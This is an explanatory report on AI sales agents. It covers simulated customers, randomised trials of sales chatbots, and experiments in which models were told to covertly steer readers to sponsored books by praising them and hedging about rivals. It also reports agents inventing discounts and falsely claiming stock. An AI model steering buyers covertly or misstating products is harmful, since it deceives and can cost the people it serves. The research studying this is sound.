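In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones whose decisions were on record. An AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service had talked to 2,790 parents looking for partners for their children, and 793 of them had paid. Chen gave a language model a real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the parent's next message, and compared that message with the parent's real one. A second model labelled both.

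The simulated parents showed more interest than the real ones. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated messages. These parents weighed up the offer in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulations of parents who did pay were about right on average, although these simulated parents also weighed up the offer more often than the real ones.

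Chen tried to make simulated customers more resistant by telling the model that it may be bored, curt or impatient. Simulated non-buyers then resisted about as much as real ones, but simulated buyers became too reluctant. The model could act uninterested but didn't accurately predict which parents would lose interest.

This error can mislead a developer choosing between sales tactics. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated parents weighed the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so a test on simulated parents would overrate agents that pitch a lot. Chen's data come from one service in a culture where people often refuse indirectly, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

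In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same customer-service tasks to an AI agent. The simulators were too cooperative, as in matchmaking, and rarely pushed back when the agent made mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so progress in AI may not solve the problem by itself. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers were a particularly poor match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, which is a reason for extra caution about a benchmark of Indian phone buyers.

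Models and people are also persuaded by different arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used messages from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. Eight models played the people who had posted, and their agreement with those people was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People responded better to replies that raised new points, and models to replies that stayed close to the original post. The models agreed with each other much more than with people, so a developer who gets the same result from simulated customers run on two different models may only have found a bias that the models share.

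### From simulated scores to real purchases

A score can match human ratings closely and still fail to predict sales, because raters judge how good a conversation looks. In SmartSalesBench, the measure of persuasive quality correlates with human judgements at r = 0.81, yet conversations that ended in a simulated purchase scored lower on it than those that did not (5.48 against 6.12).

Some researchers have checked simulated shoppers against real behaviour, though not in sales conversations. Li and colleagues' *SimGym* study covers design changes in 50 online shops. In 77% of cases, the simulation correctly predicted whether shoppers would add products to their baskets more often or less often, and its predictions correlated with the real changes in behaviour at r = 0.55. These simulated shoppers had profiles based on each shop's own visitors, and without those profiles the predictions were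 no better than chance.

Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past marketing tests at a large online retailer and correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of them. Always predicting an improvement would have been right 57% of the time, and the real effects were so small that repeating the same tests on real customers would have given the same direction only 69% of the time. The simulation greatly exaggerated the size of the effects, but adjusting it to customers' earlier behaviour corrected much of this.

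To establish that a benchmark predicts sales, researchers would have to run the same kind of check on sales agents. They could score 20 agents on simulated customers, publish a prediction for each, randomly assign real customers to the agents and count purchases net of returns. Tannenbaum did part of this by testing Javo on both SalesLLM and SmartSalesBench and then comparing it with a general model on live websites. With only two agents, however, a benchmark with no predictive value would still pick the better seller half the time. Even 20 agents would give only a rough answer, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.77. Researchers would also need to repeat the study for different products, because simulated customers that behave realistically when buying phones may not do so when buying insurance.

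For now, simulated customers are most useful for finding faults that a developer can correct without knowing how real customers would decide. In SalesLLM, some agents invented discounts to close a deal, although their instructions told them to stick to the product information. In a published excerpt, the agent with the higher score told a runner shopping for shoes, "We have your size in stock", before the runner had mentioned a size.

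## How much do AI sales agents change what live shops sell?

To measure how much its agent adds to sales, a shop has to choose at random which visitors to offer it to, then compare purchases by everyone who was offered the agent, including those who ignored it, with purchases by everyone who wasn't. Comparing visitors who chat with visitors who don't can't show this, because those who chat may already have been more likely to buy, a problem that also affects Amazon's figures for its assistant.

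Suppose a shop shows a chat button to 10,000 visitors chosen at random and hides it from another 10,000, with these results:

| Group | Visitors | Buyers | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the agent and chatted | 800 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Offered the agent but did not chat | 9,200 | 138 | 1.5% |
| Everyone offered the agent | 10,000 | 218 | 2.18% |
| Everyone not offered it | 10,000 | 200 | 2.00% |

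Visitors who chatted bought almost seven times as often as those who saw the button and ignored it. But the purchase rate was 2.18% among everyone offered the agent and 2.00% among everyone not offered it. This difference, called the intention-to-treat effect, is only 0.18 percentage points, or 18 extra purchases, an increase of 9%. If the button made no difference to people who ignored it, 62 of the 80 buyers who chatted would have bought anyway.

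The shop can't leave out the 9,200 who didn't chat, because it doesn't know which visitors in the control group would have chatted if they could. The button may also distract or annoy people who never use it, and the shop needs to count any sales lost that way. But counting everyone makes a modest effect hard to tell from chance. In this example the margin of error is about 40 purchases either way, so the 18 extra purchases could be due to chance.

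### Telephone bots and disclosure

The best-known early experiment took place before large language models were in common use. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 of a lender's customers to receive tightly scripted telephone sales calls from a bot or a human worker. When nobody told customers that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones.

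Telling customers at the start of the call that they were talking to a bot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7% in relative terms. If 10 in 100 customers bought from the undisclosed bot, about 2 in 100 would buy from it after disclosure. Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure didn't make the bot less competent, so the researchers attribute the effect to prejudice against machines. Customers with earlier experience of AI reacted less strongly.

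Later disclosure reduced the damage to sales, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher. The company told some customers about the bot at the beginning, some after the conversation and some only after they had bought. Those told later may still have minded dealing with a bot, since they heard the sales pitch, and in some cases bought, before they knew.

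Applying the 79.7% figure to today's agents would be a mistake. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform and found that disclosing that the caller was a bot reduced response rates by only about 11%. The two figures measure different things, though, because a driver who responds to a call about freight work isn't buying anything.

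Telling website customers that they are chatting with an AI may add little to what they already assume. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label still said afterwards that they had been talking to a chatbot. They were discussing public policy rather than shopping, but online shoppers who click a chat button probably expect a machine too. People who answer the phone are more likely to expect a human, so hearing at the start of a call that the caller is an AI may surprise them more.

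### A chatbot for shoppers with questions

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested a newer kind of agent at a large international shopping platform. In September and October 2023, the platform randomised 44,614 shoppers who contacted customer service with a question before buying. About two-thirds reached an AI chatbot that could answer in any language. The others received the platform's usual automatic message that no service was available.

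Sales per shopper were 16.3% higher with the chatbot, a gain of 27 cents on about $1.69. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 5% to 28%. The conversion rate rose from about 6.0% to 7.3%, while the amount each buyer spent did not reliably change. The chatbot therefore seems to have increased the number of buyers more than the size of their orders.

The comparison is fair because every shopper had asked for help before the platform assigned them to a group. This also means the 16.3% increase applies only to shoppers who ask for help. If they accounted for a tenth of a shop's sales, the same effect would raise total sales by only 1.6%.

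A message refusing help is also a weak comparison, and may even have driven some shoppers away, so Fang and colleagues compared the chatbot with human staff as well. Sales per shopper were 3.7% higher with the chatbot and the conversion rate was 1.0% lower, but both differences could easily be chance. The margin of error for the sales difference runs from about −6% to +14%, so the chatbot could be somewhat worse than staff or noticeably better.

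Sales were highest when the chatbot answered first and passed unresolved questions to a person. They were 25.0% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with human staff alone, though the evidence for the second difference is weaker. A shop that replaces its staff with a chatbot may therefore lose sales it could have made by keeping both.

### The Javo trial

Tannenbaum's trial of Javo, published in October 2026, is closer to what a shop owner needs to know because it randomised all visitors, not just those with questions. The 100 websites had 14.8 million visitors. About 2.6 million saw no agent, 5.6 million were offered Javo and 5.7 million were offered an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 sites that already had staff for live chat, another 0.9 million were offered a human. Returning visitors stayed in the same group. Both AI agents disclosed in their greeting that they were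 AI, so the trial measured how well agents sell with disclosure but not how disclosure affects sales.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo and no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1% to +14.9% |
| Javo and no agent | Conversion rate, all visitors | +8.0% | +4.1% to +11.9% |
| Javo and GPT-5.2 agent | Conversion rate, visitors who chatted | +21.6% | +16.9% to +26.3% |
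| Javo and GPT-5.2 agent | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2% to +22.6% |
| Javo and human staff | Conversion rate, visitors who chatted | +0.5% | −5.0% to +6.0% |

The 10.0% is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes the roughly 92% of visitors who never wrote to Javo. It is an average across sites, and Tannenbaum estimates that a new site could expect anything from 2.3% to 17.7%. That range applies to sites like those in the trial, many of which came through Tannenbaum's clients and business contacts. The trial sites were mostly businesses whose customers ask a lot of questions before buying, such as furniture shops and resorts, so a shop that sells batteries would probably gain less.

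Comparing only visitors who chatted is reasonable for the two AI agents, though it is usually misleading. Both agents had the same button and greeting, and visitors sent their first message before either model had written anything. Almost identical shares of visitors chatted, 8.07% with Javo and 8.06% with the GPT-5.2 agent. The two groups should therefore have been alike at the start, and the difference in their purchases should come from the conversations.

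Tannenbaum also gave the GPT-5.2 agent extra instructions from a professional sales trainer, so Javo was competing with an agent that had been told how to sell. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6, which might narrow the gap.

The comparison with human staff is less reliable. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo bought or took another agreed step, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. Customers rated the conversations almost equally, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But visitors could see whether they would chat with an AI or a named person, and only 5.8% of those offered human chat used it, so the people who chose to chat may have differed between the groups. The staff were also the sites' regular employees rather than the best salespeople available, and half had been there for about two years or less.

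Whether AI agents match human staff may also depend on the task. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, found AI callers substantially less effective than humans at getting people to repay overdue loans. Unlike shoppers who open a chat in a furniture shop, people who owe money would usually prefer to avoid the conversation.

Tannenbaum used a non-inferiority test to check whether Javo was about as good as staff. This kind of test checks that a new option isn't worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The trial's plan gives the margin as 10%, but the abstract and results give it as 7%. Javo passes either way, because the lower end of its margin of error is −5.0%. The discrepancy still matters for the trial's credibility, because a researcher who can change the margin after seeing the data can make almost any result pass. Tannenbaum,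 whose company sells Javo, doesn't claim to have registered the plan publicly or had the statistics independently reviewed, so readers can't check which margin came first.

An agent that closed sales by pressure or false promises might cause more returns and complaints. Tannenbaum found no increase in either. Buyers returned 4.0% of orders in the Javo group and 4.1% in the group with no agent. Customers cancelled 11.9% and 12.2% of bookings, and complaints per 1,000 visitors were 0.18 and 0.20. Fang and colleagues followed purchases for a year and also found no significant change in returns with their chatbot.

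Javo cost about 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for human staff. In the INFORMS release, Luo suggested that companies could use the labour savings to lower prices, though a shop could equally keep the money. Customers benefit more immediately from getting an answer when no staff are available.

### Do Javo's figures fit together?

The 16.9% gain in revenue per visitor over the GPT-5.2 agent is surprisingly large. About 92% of visitors in each group never chatted, and they saw the same site with the same button, so the whole difference has to come from the 8% who did. The overall gain is then

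$$\text{overall gain} = r \times u$$

where *r* is the share of the GPT-5.2 group's revenue that comes from visitors who chat, and *u* is the relative increase in revenue from those visitors when Javo replaces the GPT-5.2 agent. If their orders stay the same size, *u* is the 21.6% increase in conversion. For the overall gain to reach 16.9%, *r* would have to be 78%. In other words, 8% of visitors would have to bring in more than three-quarters of the revenue.

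Tannenbaum's own planning assumptions suggest a much lower share. Tannenbaum assumed that 8% of visitors would chat, 8% of those would buy, and 2.2% of all visitors would buy. Visitors who chat would make up 0.08 × 0.08 / 0.022 = 29% of buyers, and Javo's overall gain would be about 6%. If 11% of those who chat bought, as on the staffed sites, the gain would rise only to about 9%. Before the results came in, Tannenbaum expected a gain of 1% to 4%.

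Larger orders could explain the rest. If visitors who chat make up 29% of buyers and otherwise spend like everyone else, those who talked to Javo would need to have placed orders about 30% larger than those who talked to the GPT-5.2 agent. Tannenbaum planned to compare these order values but reports no result.

The figures also imply that a site using the GPT-5.2 agent, based on one of the strongest general models of April 2026, would have earned about 6% less per visitor than with no agent. If revenue per visitor with no agent is 100, it is 110.0 with Javo. That is 16.9% more than with the GPT-5.2 agent, which puts the GPT-5.2 figure at 110.0 / 1.169 = 94.1. This estimate is quite uncertain, with a rough range from a 12% loss to a 1% gain.

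An agent could lose sales by giving long or unhelpful answers to people who were about to buy, so a loss isn't impossible. But the conversion figures suggest a small gain. Take 10,000 visitors under the same planning assumptions:

- With no agent, 220 visitors buy. Javo raises this by 8.0%, which is about 18 more buyers.
- Of the 800 visitors who chat, 64 buy with the GPT-5.2 agent. With Javo the number is 21.6% higher, which is about 14 more buyers.
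- The GPT-5.2 agent therefore has about 4 more buyers than no agent, an increase of nearly 2%.

The GPT-5.2 agent could have raised the number of buyers by 2% and still lowered revenue by 6% if its customers placed smaller orders. The mismatch could also come from how Tannenbaum combined the sites. The revenue comparison with no agent covers 85 sites and the conversion comparison covers all 100, and averages of percentages from different sets of sites needn't agree exactly. A direct comparison of the GPT-5.2 agent with no agent would show which explanation is right. The trial collected the data for this, but Tannenbaum reports only comparisons that involve Javo.

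Javo's 10.0% gain over no agent is easier to accept, though it is also high, slightly above the 3% to 9% that Tannenbaum had expected. If visitors who chat account for 29% of revenue, Javo must have raised their spending by about 34%, roughly twice the effect that Fang and colleagues found among shoppers with questions. Javo uses a newer model and sells things that people ask more about, so the gain could be real. Until someone without a stake in Javo repeats the trial, a shop would be wise to plan for a gain of less than 10% and run its own randomised test.

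### Higher sales without persuasion or harm

Even a reliable increase in sales doesn't show that an agent changed anyone's opinion of a product. The sofa-bed shopper may already like the 580-dollar model but not know whether it will fit through a narrow door. If the agent looks up the width and the shopper orders, the agent has caused a sale without making the sofa bed seem any better. It could also cause a sale by finding a suitable model the shopper had missed.

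Another experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that a shop can lose a lot of sales when product information is missing. The platform added AI-written descriptions to product pages. Sales rose by 6.5% among products with little or no text in English, but did not rise significantly among products that already had a description of more than 50 words. If polished wording were the main cause, one would expect sales of both kinds to rise. However, the experiment tested written descriptions, not conversation, and the researchers say they cannot separate information from persuasion in their chatbot's results because the platform did not give them the transcripts.

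They also found that customers with less shopping experience on the platform responded more to its AI tools. These customers may have had the most to gain from clear answers, or they may have been the easiest to influence, and sales figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Javo transcripts are similarly ambiguous. Javo asked about the customer's needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent, which may have led to more suitable products. It also proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the basket, in 88% of conversations compared with 68%, which could have made buying easier or pressured the customer. Tannenbaum did not vary these behaviours at random, so the trial can't show which of them increased sales.

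Some of the extra purchases may not be additional in the long run. A customer who buys a lamp today because an agent answered a question might otherwise have bought it next month or from another shop. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether purchases were brought forward. The shop with the agent gains in both cases, but customers as a whole may not be buying more.

Sales figures also don't measure whether a purchase was good for the buyer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share choosing the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. A bank that offered both funds would see higher sales of the promoted fund in both cases, even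 though promoting the worse fund would leave some customers worse off.

The usual checks on returns can miss poor advice. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a small test in which a fictional customer looking for office space mentioned that the business might outgrow it after six months. A model instructed to act as a sales representative recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. A real customer who signed would count as a conversion immediately but might not regret the contract until six months later.

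## Can a chatbot steer shoppers to sponsored products without their noticing?

A chatbot can earn its owner more money without selling more products, by steering buyers to the ones that earn the owner the most. Salvi and colleagues measured this steering in an experiment with e-book readers and tested whether people noticed it. When they told chatbots to promote certain books, most readers chose one of those books, and fewer than one in four reported any bias.

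### Five ways to choose a book

The Princeton University researchers recruited Americans who read e-books at least one day a week and ran the experiment in January and February 2026. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated recent titles, priced from about 3 to 10 dollars, and picked one to receive. One group used a search page. The other four groups chatted with an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235B, chosen at random. For each request, the assistant fetched five matching books, one of which the system had randomly marked as sponsored.

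The groups differed in how the system promoted the sponsored books. The search page put them at the top, two in every ten results. In the simplest chat group, the assistant displayed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the active persuasion group, the model wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to promote the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was sponsored. A fourth group received the same persuasion, but the researchers warned them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled each sponsored book "Sponsored". For the last group, the researchers instructed the model to persuade without arousing suspicion and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

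| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat, active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat, active persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

The baseline for the persuasion rates in the first column is 20%. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average a sponsored book was no better, and no closer to the reader's taste, than the other four. Readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book one time in five, however carefully they chose. If publishers had paid to promote their best titles, a rate of 40% might only have meant that those books were better.

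Position alone had little effect. The search group's 22.4% could differ from 20% by chance, and the plain chat's 26.8% is above 20% but not reliably above the search group's rate. The claim that persuasion nearly tripled the rate uses the search group as its baseline, where promotion hardly worked. The plain chat is a closer comparison because readers used the same interface, and active persuasion raised its rate by 34 percentage points. If the pitch put nobody off a sponsored book, it changed the choice of almost half of the readers who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one.

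Salvi and colleagues told the models not to be afraid of being explicit, and that participants had consented to deception. All five models complied. A shop couldn't truthfully claim that its customers had given such consent, and some models might push less hard without that assurance. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book under active persuasion ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. The study found no reliable differences between models, but with only about 80 readers per model in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points.

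### Warm words for one book and caveats for the rest

To find out how the models persuaded, the researchers read a sample of chats and defined eleven tactics, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Three newer language models checked every book description in the 1,207 chats from the persuasion groups for these tactics. The researchers counted a tactic only if all three found it.

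Under active persuasion, the models used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. They tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often and were 43 points more likely to credit them with a reception that nobody could check in the catalogue. Provably false praise was rare, with a difference of 3 points between sponsored and other books. The models attached caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer.

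A sales agent could treat the sofa-bed shopper the same way. Without saying anything inaccurate, it might write a warm paragraph on how well guests will sleep on the 850-dollar model, then describe the 580-dollar one as "a basic sofa bed with a thinner mattress".

Treating the rival books less favourably seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored one. Salvi and colleagues compared chats in which a model treated all five books alike with chats in which it used a tactic as one-sidedly as possible. Readers were 21 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the model hedged only about the rivals. The difference was 19 points for thin descriptions of rivals and 12 for personalisation. Praise showed no such link, but nearly every chat contained it, so there were few chats without it for comparison.

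These links are only associations because, although readwere assigned to groups at random, the models picked their tactics in response to each reader. A reader who asks for "anything good" gives the model more room to hedge about the alternatives than one who wants a spy novel set in Berlin, and may also be easier to sway. The tactic would then correlate with the reader's choice even if it had no effect. Researchers could test whether the tactic affects choices by telling the model to hedge in some chats, chosen at random, and only to praise in others.

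Models told to hide their intent persuaded 40.7% of readers, a drop of about 20 points but still twice the baseline. They also largely stopped writing thin descriptions of the rivals (the gap fell from 42 points to 8) and personalised far less. This change in tactics statistically accounts for a little over half of the drop in persuasion, though the same caution about cause applies.

### What readers noticed

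After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books that the system seemed to favour. A participant's detection score is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, so someone who ticked two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

The 17.9% for active persuasion is an average of these scores, not the share of readers who noticed the chatbot's bias. It is the 22.3% of readers who reported bias multiplied by their average accuracy of 80.1%. Readers who suspected bias usually identified the promoted book, so the low scores come mainly from readers who suspected nothing.

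About one reader in nine reported bias on the search page, but those readers then ticked sponsored books little more often than chance would predict, so some suspicion doesn't come from noticing actual bias. Under concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, which is not reliably more than on the search page or in the plain chat. Those who did were right 68% of the time, which suggests that some of them had noticed the steering.

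Asking about "bias" probably understated how much participants noticed. In the labelled group, about 60% reported no bias, even though the researchers had warned everyone and marked the sponsored books. That many people are unlikely to have missed both the warning and the labels. Some may have thought that an openly labelled recommendation isn't biased, or that the advice was good. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. In either case, more people would probably have reported the promotion if asked a plainer question, such as whether the assistant was promoting particular books.

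Shoppers miss other kinds of advertising too. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertisements styled as news articles, cites earlier research in which only 9% of 800 adults recognised such an advertisement. In the book experiment, readers who used the search page scored lower on detection than any chat group. They also had less to detect, because the promotion there barely affected their choices.

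### An earlier test with two novels

People noticed the steering far more in an earlier experiment, despite the paper's title, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had 528 people in the United Kingdom chat for ten minutes with a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then say which one they would want to buy. For each participant, the researchers instructed the assistant to favour one of the books subtly and without lying.

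In one chat, a reader said they liked fantasy and crime. The assistant was supposed to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel, but conceded that *Kafka on the Shore* was closer to fantasy. It then asked whether the reader enjoyed reading outside their usual genres. When the reader said yes, it praised their adventurous spirit and gave that as a reason to read *Norwegian Wood*.

The share of participants who chose a given book differed by 36 percentage points depending on which book the assistant favoured. Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of consumers who would switch if the steering went the other way. The experiment had no group with a neutral assistant, so the 36 points compare pushes in opposite directions. The effect of a push compared with no push must be smaller, about 18 points if steering works equally well in both directions, so the 36 points aren't directly comparable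 with the 34 points that active persuasion added in the Princeton experiment. A smaller trial with 138 participants and the openly available Llama 3.1 70B gave similar results.

When participants were asked whether the bot had tried to influence their choice, 61% said yes, and 96% of those named the right book. The steering was easier to spot than at Princeton because the instructions explained that the bot acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, there were only two books to watch, and participants could earn a £2 bonus for answering correctly. The bot also steered everyone, so participants who said yes out of general suspicion were right. The 61% therefore probably overstates how many shoppers would notice steering unprompted, while the 22% at Princeton probably understates it.

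The assistant influenced participants who had noticed the steering as well as those who hadn't, and there is only weak evidence that it influenced the second group more. Some participants may have recognised the steering only when asked about it, after they had chosen.

### Do labels and warnings help?

In the Princeton experiment, 55.5% of readers who saw labels and a warning chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points fewer than among readers who saw neither. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 1, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but the labelled group took part two weeks later, so readers weren't randomly assigned to see labels. Readers received the warning and the labels together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

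Even a fall of 13 points would leave the persuasion rate at about 48%, more than double the baseline. Labels and a warning may have weakened the persuasion somewhat, but they fell far short of eliminating it.

One likely reason is that the label shows readers that a book is sponsored, but not that the model has played down the other four. The models also occasionally countered the label by presenting sponsorship as a mark of quality, as if a book were sponsored because readers loved it.

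Labels may still affect how people regard the chatbot. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. According to the researchers' account in AIhub, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026), one was ordinary, one slipped undisclosed ads into its answers and one labelled its sponsored suggestions. Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants noticed no ads. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the ordinary chatbot's, but found the chatbot with labels less trustworthy and more intrusive. A provider that labels its ads clearly may therefore lose users' trust without losing many sponsored sales, which gives it a reason to keep labels faint.

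These results are rough. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each chatbot had about 60 users, so a figure of 49% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A discussant whose slides appear on the website of the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, also asked whether some of the study's null results came from a lack of statistical power.

A more general disclosure did no better in the experiment with virtual index funds by Greubel and colleagues. Some investors learned that their chatbot came from a bank, played by another participant, who would earn a bonus if they chose a particular fund, but they didn't learn which fund. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of these investors chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of investors who had heard nothing about a bank. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, so a modest benefit is possible. However,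 investors who don't know which fund earns the bonus can do little except distrust all the advice, which would have been a mistake for those whose chatbot promoted the better fund.

### Did readers really want the books?

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots genuinely convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would readily have swapped their book for the dollar on offer. But 37.6% of the active persuasion group kept the book, compared with 33.1% of the search group, and the difference could be due to chance.

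"Conviction" is too strong a word for how readers felt about the books they chose. The books cost $7.40 on average, but more than 60% of readers in every group preferred a dollar. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everybody took the money. Participants on a paid research platform may, however, care more about cash than most shoppers do.

The averages could also hide a difference within the persuasion group, because Salvi and colleagues don't report separately how many sponsored and unsponsored books readers kept. If the 61% who chose a sponsored book kept it 33% of the time and the others kept theirs 45%, the overall rate would be 0.61 × 33% + 0.39 × 45% = 37.7%. That is almost exactly what the researchers found, even though the steered readers in this example cared less about their books.

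The keep rates could also be similar without readers having been convinced of anything. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the system had already picked five that matched the request. If a reader would have enjoyed any of the five about equally, steering changes the title but leaves the reader almost no worse off, and about as likely to keep the book.

Some readers changed their minds after the researchers revealed the sponsorship and repeated the offer. In the active persuasion group, 26 of about 152 keepers now took the dollar, while 5 people switched the other way. Each of the three persuasion groups fell by about 5 points, a net loss of roughly one keeper in seven. This could be the share of readers who regretted a choice the chatbot had talked them into.

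The plain chat group's results make that reading doubtful. Its assistant only showed the sponsored book first, and nearly three-quarters of the group picked an unsponsored book. Yet its keep rate also fell, by 3.2 points, and the falls in the persuasion groups were not reliably larger. The keep rate fell by 5.0 points in the labelled group, even though its members had known all along which books were sponsored. Some of the change therefore probably came from the debriefing.

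The debriefing presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Some readers may have given up the book because the deception annoyed them, which Salvi and colleagues also consider likely. Asking the same question twice can also suggest that a different answer is expected. Other readers may have kept a book they no longer wanted because they disliked admitting that a chatbot had fooled them. True regret could therefore be higher or lower than measured. The researchers could have learned more by giving a random half of the participants a neutral message before repeating the question.

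The data support the more modest conclusion that steering did not, on average, leave readers with books they valued noticeably less. Once they knew everything, 32.4% of the active persuasion group still wanted their book, compared with 31.8% of the search group.

### Would it work for a sofa bed?

That finding may not carry over to products that differ more. A reader loses very little by ending up with the second-best of five good novels, but the sofa-bed shopper who is steered to the 850-dollar model instead of the 580-dollar one pays 270 dollars more and is worse off unless the extra comfort is worth that much to them.

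The experiment also made steering easier than it would be in an ordinary shop. Participants were not spending their own money and had to choose a book to complete the study, which usually took about 11 minutes. The researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone about to spend 850 dollars can read reviews, ask a friend or wait a few days. But a real advertiser would promote products to the people most likely to want them, not at random, which could make the persuasion stronger. The effect of repeated use is harder to predict, since customers might come to trust the assistant or learn to discount its advice.

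Greubel and colleagues tested a chatbot that advised people on a more expensive kind of product, investment funds. One fund charged more for each purchase and the other charged more on the final value, so investors had to do some arithmetic to see which was better for the amount they had chosen to invest. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund, but the chatbot could move investors towards either one. People may depend more on a chatbot for such a choice than for choosing a novel. However, with the experiment's fees and average returns, the worse fund cost an investor less than 10 pence, so it remains uncertain whether people would be as easy to steer with their actual savings.

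Zac and Gal (2025), in *The price of advice*, also studied real spending, using a laboratory experiment to test how AI recommenders affect purchases. According to a summary in the online publication ProMarket, shoppers who relied on conversational AI tended to spend more, even when they didn't get better products for the money. Counting sponsored choices wouldn't capture this extra spending, because a shopper can overspend on a product that nobody sponsored.

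Some tests with expensive products involve no buyers. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site and can offer two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The test records whether the model mentions the sponsored flight, describes it favourably, or hides its price or sponsorship. This can show which models steer travellers towards the more expensive flight, but not how many travellers would book it.

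The 61.2% rate comes from a Princeton study in which every participant had to choose one of the books on display. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a recommendation and choose nothing, so a sponsor who pays for mentions in a general chatbot should probably expect a smaller share of users to act on them.

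## What makes a conversational AI persuasive to a buyer?

Researchers know more about how much AI systems persuade people than about why. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies report changes in attitudes or behaviour but almost never measure the psychological processes behind them. The best evidence on causes comes from experiments that vary one feature of a chatbot, such as how many facts it gives or what it knows about the user. Few of these experiments involve buying, and a feature that makes a chatbot persuasive about politics may not help it sell a product.

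### Facts, accurate or not

The largest experiments, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, are about politics. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Some changes to the AI system increased this effect much more than others.

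| Change to the AI system | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A version of GPT-4o with newer general training by OpenAI | 3.50 |
| A second model, trained to predict persuasion, picks the best of at least 12 replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
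| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

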